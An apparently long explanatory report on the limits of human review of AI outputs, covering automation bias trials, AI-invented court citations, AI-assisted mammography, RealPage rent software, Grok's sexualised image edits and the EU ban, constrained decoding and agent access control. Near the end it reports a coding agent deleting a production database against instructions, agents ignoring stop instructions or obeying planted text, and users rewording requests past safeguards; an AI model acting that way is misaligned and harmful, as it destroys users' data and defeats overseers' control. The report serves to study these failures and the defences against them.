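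Changing what reviewers see can help them catch AI errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. Half were told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, saw a traffic light summarising three other AI models' ratings of ChatGPT's advice. The advice contained errors in three of the six cases, and these doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. Some of the gain presumably came from the second opinion that the three models provided. The wording of accuracy information matters too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified images with an AI's help. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who had been told that it was wrong 20% of the time erred on 13% of images, compared with 20% for people told that it was right 80% of the time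 and 29% for people told nothing.

### Invented citations in court

Language models sometimes invent court cases. This error is unusually easy to check, because a lawyer can look up whether a case exists. Anyone who signs a filing in US federal court also certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims, and judges can punish those who didn't.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal-technology company Vaquill.

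The 2,184 cases in Charlotin's database include filings by people who represent themselves as well as by lawyers, and a column shows who used the AI. The database leaves out invented citations that no judge wrote about, according to the scope note in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*. Nobody knows how many AI-drafted filings lawyers checked properly, so the count can't show how often they catch errors. A tripling of the count in ten months could be due to more people using AI for legal work, judges learning to look for invented citations, or lawyers becoming more careless.

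The database does establish that even an easy check with a penalty attached fails often enough to burden the courts. Adding more lawyers' names to a document does not solve the problem. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in a Delaware case found three lawyers in breach of professional rules over one brief. The local lawyer took responsibility for its errors, although he or she had received it at the last minute. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal contained police testimony that ChatGPT had made up. The trial record would have shown that no officer had given that testimony.

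Someone caught the error in each of these cases, usually the court or the opposing party. Neither had written the document, and the opposing party stood to gain from finding a mistake.

### The older evidence from government

Doubts about human review of public-sector algorithms go back to simpler systems. Many American courts use statistical scores, called risk assessments, to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. A judge makes the final decision, which defenders of the scores have called a safeguard.

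In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict the risk posed by real defendants, with or without a score to help. The workers who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. They couldn't judge how accurate the score was, or how accurate they were themselves. The score also pushed their predictions towards higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones. Online workers don't have a judge's training or the defendant in front of them, but the experiment showed that giving a person the final say can introduce new errors.

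In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. He also thought the policies did harm, because promising human oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty tools and shifts the blame to front-line staff when a tool fails. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm.

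The experiments with coders and clinicians mostly support his first conclusion, although "can't" is too strong for people who catch half the errors. His proposal is harder to dismiss, and medicine already has something close to it.

### Where people and AI did better together

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to that arrangement or to one that used AI. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

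Sánchez reports that radiologists using the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. These extra detections would matter less if screening with AI also missed more of the dangerous cancers, so the trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups.

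The MASAI trial is much stronger evidence than any experiment with invented cases, but it covered only one country and one AI system. It did not measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. It also measured something different from Anthropic's test. MASAI compared radiologists' screening with and without AI. It did not count how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught, and no group relied on the AI alone.

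Other trials had similar results. In one that Sánchez describes, doctors found a precancerous growth in 40% of colonoscopy patients without software that highlights possible growths, and in 55% with it. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. They corrected 384 of their own errors and changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones. When they first disagreed with the AI and then overruled it, they were right only 32% of the time. How often reviewers overrule a system is therefore a poor measure of how many errors they catch.

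After four Polish clinics introduced AI for routine use in colonoscopies, the share of colonoscopies done without it in which experienced doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. Other changes over the same months could explain the drop, but we would expect it if the doctors had come to depend on the AI's prompts. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, also described by Sánchez, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, barely more than the 74% scored by those without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

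### What separates the good results from the bad

Part of the answer is how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that, for cases the AI gets right, its help raises a person's success rate by G percentage points, and that, for cases it gets wrong, it lowers the rate by L points. If e is the share of cases that the AI gets wrong, people do better with it than without it as long as

e < G/(G + L).

Sánchez cites a small study in which breast-screening readers found 71% of certain cancers unaided but 39% when an AI had failed to flag them, so L was 32. If the AI's prompts added 5 points on the cancers it did flag, readers would find more cancers with the AI than without it whenever it missed fewer than about 14% of them. The 5 is an illustration, and L comes from ten readers and a set of images chosen to contain many errors. But the formula explains how clinicians can do badly in experiments full of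 wrong advice and well in a screening programme, even if they treat the AI the same way in both.

It doesn't explain the results for Goh's doctors, whose AI was right far more often than they were. Sánchez suggests that the difference is how hard the output is to check. A radiologist can quickly look at a spot marked on a mammogram, but a proposed diagnosis comes as a fluent argument, and checking it takes much the same reasoning as working out the diagnosis from scratch. The silent defects fit this explanation too, since participants had to work out what might be wrong before they could test it. No trial has tested the idea directly.

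The court filings show that people can fail to check AI output even when checking is easy. Looking up a case takes minutes, and lawyers still didn't do it. One difference from MASAI is that a radiologist can't do the job without looking at the image, whereas a lawyer can sign a brief without opening the cases it cites, and a programmer can approve a command without reading it. People under pressure skip the check when it is a separate step and the work can proceed without it.

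The good results also come from review processes designed around the reader's limited attention. Claude Code's permission requests called for the same attention to every command. MASAI halved the number of readings for low-scoring examinations and kept the second radiologist for those most likely to show cancer. In a separate set of Norwegian data, the older version of the software, which MASAI used, gave 87% of the cancers found by screening a score of 10. If 6 women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening can find, and a tenth of all examinations score 10, then about 5% of the examinations that score 10 show cancer. That is roughly nine times the usual rate, which should also weaken the prevalence effect.

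People who form a judgement before seeing the AI's are less likely to be anchored by it. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study summarised in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could send an examination to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement found more cancers than ordinary double reading. But the radiologists in MASAI did see the AI's marks, so independence can't be essential.

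The evidence on feedback is mixed. Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study improved greatly after receiving it, but nurses in Choudhury and colleagues' study received it after every answer and still accepted half of the bad advice. Feedback may matter more to the people who run a system than to those who review its outputs. MASAI's researchers used Sweden's cancer records to learn which cancers the readers had missed. Most organisations have no equivalent, and an error that a reviewer approves is recorded in the same way as a correct output.

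None of these studies changed one feature at a time, and most of the good results come from reading medical images, which may suit this division of work better than code or prescriptions do. The hospital could still borrow from MASAI by having software score its 1,000 drafts for risk, then sending the riskiest 100 to two pharmacists and the rest to one. It would then have to follow the patients whose drafts were read by only one pharmacist, because those drafts would include any dangerous ones that the software had scored as safe.

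## Which harms can no reviewer of single outputs prevent?

Most of the failures described so far have a remedy, because a pharmacist with more time, fewer drafts and better information will catch more of the dangerous drafts. But some harms would get past even a perfect reviewer who sees each finished output on its own and nothing else. This reviewer knows the subject completely, never tires, has unlimited time and is free to refuse. An organisation can't prevent these harms by hiring or training better reviewers.

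Four kinds of harm would get past a perfect pharmacist at the hospital:

| Kind of harm | Hospital example | Why a perfect pharmacist can't prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The fault lies in how the system computed the output and does not show in it | The system reads psychiatric notes it has no right to use, then drafts a correct dose | The draft would look the same if the system had never opened the notes |
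| The harm appears only across many outputs | Women get pain relief at the low end of the normal range more often than men with the same condition | Each dose is a reasonable one |
| The output takes effect before anyone can look | A pump adjusts a patient's drip every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day | The flow has already changed |
| Making the output is itself the harm | An employee uses an image tool to undress a patient's photograph | The picture exists before the review starts |

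In the case of the psychiatric notes, the pharmacist's sensitivity (d′) is zero, so being more suspicious only blocks more good drafts.

People can detect the unequal pain relief by comparing many patients, but not by reading one draft at a time. If 50% of men and 60% of women get a low dose, the hospital would have to compare nearly 400 patients of each sex to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. An auditor could make that comparison in an afternoon with a spreadsheet.

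### A rent that looks like any other

A dispute over American rents involves both a fault hidden in the computation and a harm spread over many outputs. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government sued it in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case in January 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the allegations and explains the settlement. RealPage denies wrongdoing, and the government's case against it never went to trial.

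According to the department, the software drew on private information from the systems that landlords use to run their buildings, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. RealPage used this information to train models that predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment and how likely a current tenant was to renew. Two of its three products also used private data from competing landlords when calculating the rent for a particular building. The landlord received a recommended rent and could accept or reject it.

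Suppose a building has ten empty apartments listed at $2,000 a month. The manager doesn't know how the building across the street is doing and would normally cut the rent to $1,900 to fill them. But the software has data showing that that building is nearly full and has just renewed several leases at $2,050, so it recommends staying at $2,000. The manager sees the same rent as last month and approves it. A perfect reviewer would probably approve it too, because an honest calculation from the building's own records could have produced the same number.

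At least one of the landlords, Willow Bridge, reviewed the recommendations daily, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on its separate settlement with the company, which manages more than 240,000 apartments. The government's complaint was about the data behind the recommendations and the way landlords used them, which a more careful daily review would not have changed.

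Private data might still raise recommended rents on average, but the effect would be hard to detect in any one recommendation. Suppose using it adds $40 to a typical recommendation, while recommendations made without it for similar apartments vary with a standard deviation of $200. The d′ is then 0.2, and to stop 80% of the recommendations that used private data, a reviewer would have to refuse about 74% of those that didn't.

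Giving the manager more information helps with many other errors but could make this one worse. To judge whether a rival's private data had influenced a rent, the manager might ask to see the data, which would give the landlord information that competitors are supposed to keep from one another. The software could instead list its sources without showing their contents. But if it uses the same sources for every apartment, an inspector needs to check them only once, rather than for each rent.

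The manager also works for the landlord, who gains from higher rents, so even a manager who could see the whole problem would have little reason to refuse the recommendation. The tenants would have a reason to object, but they never see it.

### How small differences add up

The government also alleged that the software aligned the prices of competing landlords, partly through rules that RealPage called guardrails. These rules used competitors' data to set a floor and a ceiling for each rent, but only the floor was binding. If the range was $1,800 to $2,200, for example, the software might recommend $2,310 in a strong market but never less than $1,800 in a weak one. Both are plausible rents, so a reviewer looking at either would have no reason to suspect that the rule favoured increases.

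A limit on daily changes can have a similar effect. If rents could rise by up to 5% in a day but fall by no more than 2%, a rent that alternated between the largest rise and the largest fall would be 33% higher after 20 days, even though every daily change stayed within the limit.

The extra cost to each tenant may be small, but the software can add it to many tenants' rents. WSOC-TV reports that North Carolina's attorney general alleged landlords used RealPage to set rents for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas. If a pricing rule added $10 a month to the rent of each of 240,000 apartments, the number Willow Bridge manages, tenants would pay almost $29 million more a year.

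A manager working for one landlord couldn't find such a pattern, because the evidence is spread across competitors' buildings. Someone who compared rents across a whole city might find it, and RealPage was better placed to look for it than any of its customers.

### What the settlement changed

The government and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, as Fortune (2025) reported, but it agreed to change its software and to let outsiders inspect it. The terms include both computational and organisational controls:

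| Term | Kind of control |
|---|---|
| The software may not use competitors' private data at run time, with some exceptions | Computational |
| Private data from competing landlords must be at least 12 months old, and not from active leases, before RealPage trains models on it | Computational |
| Models trained on such data may not pick up geographic differences finer than the whole country, or finer than a state for three existing models | Computational |
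| Limits on daily price changes must be the same in both directions | Computational, but the landlord chooses the percentage |
| RealPage may not obstruct, discourage or penalise a landlord's rejection of a recommendation | Organisational |
| RealPage may not discuss pricing strategies, or trends based on private data, at meetings of its customers | Organisational |
| A monitor checks compliance for three years, and the government can inspect the code | Organisational |

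The first exception to the run-time rule applies when a building has less than two years of its own data and its owner has no comparable building whose data the software can use instead. The software may then use another owner's data, but that data must come from a different metropolitan area, and RealPage may not use it for two competing owners in the same area. The second exception lets RealPage continue limited use of information it collected by surveying landlords before 30 September 2024.

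The age limit on training data stops the models from learning from recent market conditions. A lease can be more than 12 months old and still be active, so the settlement also excludes active leases. For convenience, it treats every lease in a database copy at least 16 months old as inactive. A few active leases may still be included, since about 7% of American leases run for more than a year. The settlement allows RealPage to train only one model on competitors' private rents, which predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer.

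The geographic limits address a different risk, which is that a model could learn the private conditions of a local market and apply them to competitors there. The U.S. Department of Justice allowed the three existing models to differ by state because states tend to be larger than the local markets in its complaint.

The terms also address the lopsided price range: a landlord must now be able to let recommendations fall below the floor by the same percentage as they can exceed the ceiling. In the earlier example, software that can go 5% above the $2,200 ceiling must also be able to go 5% below the $1,800 floor, to $1,710.

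The right to reject a recommendation is the only term that directly protects output review, but it does little about the hidden data, because even a manager who is completely free to refuse sees only a number. The right matters if a landlord has its own reason to charge less, and it would matter more if RealPage had pressed landlords to accept its recommendations.

The monitor, by contrast, can interview employees, collect documents and report to the government each year, while the government can examine the code and ask how RealPage trains its models. Both inspect the process that produces the rents, so they could discover a forbidden data source without judging any particular rent. RealPage's own compliance officer must also audit the company's use of borrowed data and attend its customer meetings.

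### Did the court approve it, and does it change much?

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the judgment in mid-May 2026. MLex reported the approval on 18 May in *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), and Dixon (2026) reported it the next day in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. MLex's summary, unlike its headline, calls the approval preliminary and includes the states that had joined the lawsuit. But WSOC-TV reports that the judge approved the final judgment, and North Carolina's attorney general told the station that the state's own case was continuing. The judgment is due to last seven years, but the government can end it after four.

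The judge's approval is weak evidence that the terms will work, because a court reviewing such a settlement asks only whether it falls within a reasonable range and leaves the choice of remedy largely to the government.

The American Antitrust Institute, a group that favours stricter enforcement, doubts that the terms solve the problem. Its senior counsel, David Fisher, describes RealPage as the manager of an algorithmic cartel, collecting competitors' information and setting common pricing rules for them. In its comments to the government, *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the institute asked how the terms would prevent either practice, and why the software could still use competitors' data that a landlord types in.

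On the second question, the wording of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) has a gap. Its definition of the data forbidden at run time leaves out anything about a competitor that a landlord enters by hand, although the department says run-time recommendations will rest only on an owner's own private data or on public data. RealPage can't train models on those entries or show them to other landlords. But if a manager learns a rival's private rents and types them in, the run-time ban doesn't stop the software from using them to price that manager's building.

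The gap is narrower than under the old system of automatic data collection, because someone has to obtain the numbers and enter them, and landlords who agree to swap private rents could still face an antitrust case. But the danger is real, because one of RealPage's products, LRO, already relies on data that landlords enter by hand, and the department acknowledges that the data has included competitors' private information.

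The objection about common rules is more fundamental because it doesn't depend on private data. Suppose 30 landlords in a city give the same software the same public listings. When one building raises its advertised rent, the software may recommend similar increases to the other 29. Each landlord now chooses some of its own limits, and RealPage may not give competing buildings in one area the same artificial demand curve, so the recommendations should differ more than before. But the landlords can still use the same underlying models. However, landlords have always been able to read one another's advertisements, and a ban on software that does so would be hard to justify unless the software makes them compete less.

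RealPage's own account gives critics some support. In a statement published by the company, its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, welcomed the government's willingness to "bless the legality of RealPage's prior and planned product changes", so RealPage had already made or planned at least some of the changes. The settlement still has some use, since RealPage may have made them because of the lawsuit, and a court can now punish it for reversing them.

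The later settlement with Willow Bridge is stricter in some ways. It generally bars the company from using outside pricing software with models trained on other owners' private data, however old. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) makes an exception for any product that meets the terms of the RealPage judgment. Willow Bridge can therefore go back to RealPage's software and avoid the stricter training rule.

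Perlman (2026) reported in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* that the government says the RealPage deal fully resolves its concerns. By settling, the government also avoided a long trial that it might have lost. The best test of whether the deal worked would be to compare rents before and after the software changed, in cities where many landlords use it and cities where few do. A monitor can confirm that RealPage removed the forbidden data, but that wouldn't show whether landlords had begun to compete harder.

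Other claims have gone further than the federal settlement. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a court in Tennessee approved settlements of tenants' lawsuits against RealPage and large landlords. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that several states are still suing and have asked the North Carolina court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal leaves them nothing to sue over.

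### When the output takes effect first

RealPage's software also has an "auto-accept" feature, which puts recommended rents into effect without waiting for approval. The landlord sets limits beforehand, such as the largest allowed increase, and the software applies every recommendation within them. Even a perfect reviewer who came in the next morning would find the new rents already in effect. The manager could change a rent for later applicants, but a tenant might already have signed a one-year lease.

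The settlement allows auto-accept if each landlord sets its own limits. The manager then decides in advance, like the committee that writes the hospital's dose table. A manager who allows increases of up to 5% approves every such increase, including any that would look foolish at the time.

However, rents don't have to take effect at once. A landlord can turn off auto-accept and make every recommendation wait for a manager, though this adds some delay. The hospital can't do the same with a pump that must respond within seconds to a fall in blood pressure. A nurse can watch the trend and stop the pump, but cannot approve each adjustment, and a pump that waited for approval would be more dangerous. Before deciding that review is impossible, an organisation should check whether the task needs that speed or whether someone has just turned off the approval step.

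### When making the output is the harm

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or transparent underwear. A user could reply to a woman's photograph with a request, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly in the same conversation. Some of the pictures showed children. X later restricted the feature, but the people in the existing pictures had already been harmed.

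A human check before posting would have kept those pictures from the public, but it would not have prevented all of the harm, because the reviewer would still have had to look at a sexual image of a child or of a woman who never agreed to it. People could instead review requests and refuse the harmful ones before the system made anything, but that would no longer be output review. It might work for a hospital with a few requests a day, but a public image tool gets far too many.

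Unlike a human reviewer, an automatic filter can delete a finished picture before anyone sees it. That is enough if the wrong lies in people seeing the picture, but if it lies in making a sexual image of someone without their consent, the system has to refuse before it makes the picture.

The European Union banned such systems in July 2026 by amending the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers realistic intimate images, video and audio of identifiable people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible vice-president of the European Commission, argued in the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough".

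Recital 12 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains the ban's scope. (Recitals introduce an EU law and guide its interpretation, but create no duties of their own.) Providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market, can break the ban by offering a system intended to make the forbidden material. They can also break it by offering a general system for which such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it. Companies may still develop systems that can generate images.

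The recital lists measures that a provider could use:

- cleaning the training data
- training the model to refuse
- safe design of prompts and controls on outputs
- guardrails while the system runs
- classifiers and filters for content
- restrictions on use
- detection of abuse
- procedures for people to report material and have the provider act on it

Most of these controls are computational. Reporting procedures are organisational, and usage restrictions and abuse detection can be either. The list, which only gives examples, does not include having a person approve each picture before its release.

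Reasonable measures must suit the particular system, and adequate ones must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get around the safeguards without significant technical changes to the system. It must also correct weaknesses that people find or report.

One objection is that no safeguard is complete. If a blocked request has a 1% chance of succeeding each time a user rewords it, and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one picture. A rule that required perfect prevention would therefore ban almost every capable image generator. The recital avoids this by accepting a sufficient reduction, but it also calls for measures that "reliably prevent" the result. It gives no number for either, so a provider can't tell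 from the text whether one success in 1,000 attempts is low enough.

A fixed number might not help much, though. The same failure rate would do far more damage in a tool with 100 million users than in one with 1,000, and attackers would quickly make any measurement out of date. The reference to the state of the art lets the standard rise as safeguards improve. But if every company's safeguards are poor, a provider may argue that it has done as much as anyone could. The requirement to show a sufficient reduction in each case should limit that argument. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

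Systems that people can download and change are harder to control. A company that runs a system on its own website can watch for misuse and add a filter for every user the same day. If it releases the system openly, it can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it. According to the recital, corrective measures depend on how the provider distributes the system.

Two intimate images can also look equally realistic even though only one is lawful, because only one was made with the consent of the person shown. As with a rent based on private data, a reviewer cannot see this difference in the output. Under the recital, systems intended to make such images should therefore include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that person's consent.

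The ban is narrower for deployers, the organisations that use these systems. They break it only if they use a system in order to make the forbidden material. A company that uses a poorly protected image tool for ordinary advertising doesn't break the ban, even if the tool produces an intimate image by accident.

Violations can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. That may persuade a large company to improve its safeguards, but the makers of an app designed to undress people don't want to constrain it, and may be hard to find. Cutting off access is then up to the services through which people reach the app. On the day the ban began to apply, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta whether such apps were available on their services and what they had done to stop them from spreading. The requests show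 that the Commission did not expect the ban alone to remove these apps, though they don't prove that any were still available.

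## How do fixed rules inside a system limit what it can produce or do?

A hard constraint can prevent a system from producing a harmful output, whereas a reviewer of finished outputs can only catch it afterward. Because the rule is fixed, its designers can also say exactly what it prevents, if certain assumptions hold. The rule may apply to the words a model writes, the actions an agent takes, or the information that can influence those actions.

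### Choosing only permitted words

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a few characters. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. In constrained decoding, a checker first tests whether each possible next token would keep the text within the rules, as Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues explain in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026). The software gives every token that fails the test a probability of zero and picks from the rest.

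In symbols, let p_j be the model's probability for token j, and let m_j be 1 if the checker allows that token and 0 if it doesn't. The software then picks token j with probability

q_j = m_j p_j / Σ_k m_k p_k.

The list of ones and zeros is the mask. Dividing by the sum makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the hospital's form has a field for a weekly methotrexate dose that may hold only 10, 15 or 20 mg, and the model writes it one digit at a time. With some invented probabilities, the mask works like this ("end" is the token that closes the field):

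| Field so far | Model's probabilities for the next token | Permitted | Probabilities after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1: 50%, 2: 20%, 5: 30% | 1, 2 | 1: 71%, 2: 29% |
| 1 | 0: 60%, 5: 30%, 2: 10% | 0, 5 | 0: 67%, 5: 33% |
| 2 | 0: 50%, 5: 50% | 0 | 0: 100% |
| 10 | end: 70%, 0: 30% | end | end: 100% |
| 15 or 20 | end: 90%, 0: 10% | end | end: 100% |

Without the mask, the model would add another zero to "10" 30% of the time, turning a normal dose into 100 mg. The mask prevents this regardless of what the patient's record contains or how badly the model was trained.

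The mask also changes how often the model chooses each permitted dose. In this example, the field is 10 mg in 48% of drafts, 15 mg in 24% and 20 mg in 29%. If the hospital had let the model write freely and discarded every draft with a forbidden dose, the shares among the remaining drafts would have been 48%, 31% and 21%. The mask makes 20 mg more common than 15 mg, although the model's own probabilities favour 15 mg, because the checker allows "2" as long as a permitted ending exists, however unlikely the model is to reach it.

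The distortion can be much larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the rules permit 17 strings of five binary digits: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. A model with no preference among them should write 00000 one time in 17, but with a mask it writes it half the time. Özgü and colleagues train a small add-on that reduces the distortion four- or fivefold on their measure and adds at most 25% to the running time.

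*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) points to a useful warning sign, a low "feasible mass". This is the paper's term for the total probability that the model gave to permitted tokens, which is the sum at the bottom of the formula. It is 70% for the first digit above. But if the record had led the model to put 99% on "5", as the start of 50 mg, the mask would still produce 10, 15 or 20, based on the last 1%. To the pharmacist, the draft would look like any other. The hospital could log the feasible mass and send drafts with a very low one for closer review.

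### What the mask guarantees

If the checker is correct and the model finishes writing, the text obeys the rules. Neither condition is trivial.

A correct checker is both sound and complete. It is sound if every token it allows leaves a way to finish the text within the rules, and complete if it allows every token that does. An unsound checker can let forbidden text through, and an incomplete one causes false blocks. Checkers are hard to build because tokens don't line up with the units the rules describe. One token may hold half a word, or the end of one field and the start of the next. The checker also has to process tens of thousands of possible tokens within milliseconds.

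Some of the shortcuts engineers have taken to reach that speed were wrong. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found fast checkers letting through forbidden text, blocking permitted tokens, or never finishing their preparation even for simple rules. Bhat and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to verify one checker, GreatGramma. They found a bug in its published design that could let the text end partway through a word or number, and they proved that the corrected version is sound and complete.

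Their theorem requires that every single character be a token, and that the rules let the model put a separator, such as a space or a new line, between any two units without changing the meaning. Formats like the hospital's form can meet the second requirement. Python may not, because spaces at the start of a line change what a Python program does.

The proof doesn't show that the model will ever finish. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) also notes that masks in general guarantee neither that the text ends nor that it means the right thing. A model can keep writing permitted text until it reaches its length limit, leaving the form incomplete. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that small models were affected most by timeouts and length limits when the rules didn't match what the task needed. The hospital's software should therefore reject any draft that stops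 before the form is complete.

An output can follow the rules and still be wrong. Maninger and colleagues tested constrained decoding on programs that send requests to online services such as Slack and Google Calendar. They turned each service's official description into rules for the model. This eliminated requests to nonexistent addresses and requests with made-up settings. When the models had to write a whole request, the share that did what the task asked roughly tripled from an average of 13%, so more than half were probably still wrong. A model could choose a real address that was wrong for the task, just as the hospital's model can choose 15 mg for a patient who needs 10.

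The researchers also had to write the rules very carefully, because faulty output tended to get through any gap in them. They checked their rules against 125 examples of code that should or shouldn't pass. They couldn't apply the method to OpenAI's GPT-4o, because the method needs access to token probabilities while the model writes. A hospital that rents a model over the internet depends on the supplier to offer this kind of control.

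### Why an instruction in a prompt enforces nothing

The hospital could avoid this work by writing "never suggest more than 20 mg" in the model's standing instructions. That instruction would change the probabilities p_j and might make "100" very unlikely, but it would not set any of them to zero.

The same difference matters more when a model can act. In 2025, a coding agent deleted a business's live production database despite clear instructions not to make any changes. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) attributes the loss to relying on an instruction when access control was available. If the agent's account had been able to read the database but not change it, the database software would have blocked the command, whatever the agent had concluded about its instructions.

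Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, calls such instructions "Pretty Please" enforcement. They can fail even without an attacker. A missing file or an error page may be enough to make an agent stray from them, and an agent that has learned to finish its task no matter what may ignore any instruction that would stop it. An attacker can also plant text that overrides them. Even a very effective instruction leaves some risk, which grows with each command the agent runs. If an instruction cut the chance that any one command was destructive to 1 in 10,000, and the commands were independent, an agent that ran 20,000 commands would still have an 86% chance of running at least one destructive command.

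Instructions are still worth writing because they help an agent plan sensibly and attempt fewer actions that will be blocked, but Baracaldo objects to counting them as a safeguard.

Not every rule can be a hard constraint, so Baracaldo places each policy on two scales. The first runs from strict to fuzzy, depending on how precisely the policy can be defined. The second runs from hard enforcement, which uses hard constraints, to soft enforcement, which uses learned constraints and prompt instructions.

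"This account may not delete records" is a strict policy, and a hard mechanism can enforce it. "Don't flatter the user" is fuzzy because nobody has a precise test for flattery, so a soft mechanism is the best available. Baracaldo sees nothing wrong with either combination. The mistake is to enforce a strict policy with a soft mechanism when a hard one exists, as happened with the database. This is easy to do because anyone can type a sentence into a prompt, and it appears to work until it fails.

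Many policies have a strict part and a fuzzy part. An organisation that wants to prevent hateful messages can block a fixed list of words, which works the same way every time but misses hateful sentences made of ordinary words. It can add a trained classifier for those. At the hospital, software can exactly enforce the strict rule, "no more than 20 mg a week", but a dose within that limit may still not meet the fuzzy one, "a suitable dose for this patient".

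### Limits on what an agent can do

Designers have several ways to limit actions, and each gives a different guarantee:

| Limit | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent can't use tools or data outside its list | The list is right, and the agent can't borrow another account's access |
| Sandbox, a sealed copy of the working environment | Damage stays inside the copy | The seal has no flaw, and nobody has left live passwords or connections inside |
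| Cap | A quantity stays below a set number | The software counts the right quantity, across every route the agent can use |
| Action monitor | No action that breaks the rules takes effect | Every action passes through the monitor, and the facts it checks are true |

Permissions are based on the principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews code changes. Its configuration file permits two tools, one for reading a proposed change and one for posting a comment, and limits the agent to 10 steps and 50,000 tokens. The software that runs the agent enforces the file, so the agent cannot delete code even if its model produces a command to do so, because it has no tool for that. It can still post a bad comment, because its task requires permission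 to comment.

A permission that suits a job in general may be too broad for one task. An assistant that shares documents must be able to send them to many people, but when its user asks it to share a report with Alice, only Alice should get it. In *Only What You've Signed Up For*, Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026) write a separate policy for each task and enforce it while the model generates the action, so the recipient field can hold only Alice and the access field only "view". They built this for diffusion models, which refine a whole output repeatedly instead of writing it from left to right. When the researchers supplied the correct policy, no attack succeeded, including attacks tailored to the defence.

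But someone has to write a policy for every task, and people won't do that for thousands of requests a day. Cardei and colleagues also had a language model derive the policy from the user's request. The system enforced the policy as strictly as before, but the policy could now be wrong, so security depended on how well the model had chosen the rules. Designers considering a product that advertises "deterministic enforcement" therefore also need to know who or what writes its rules.

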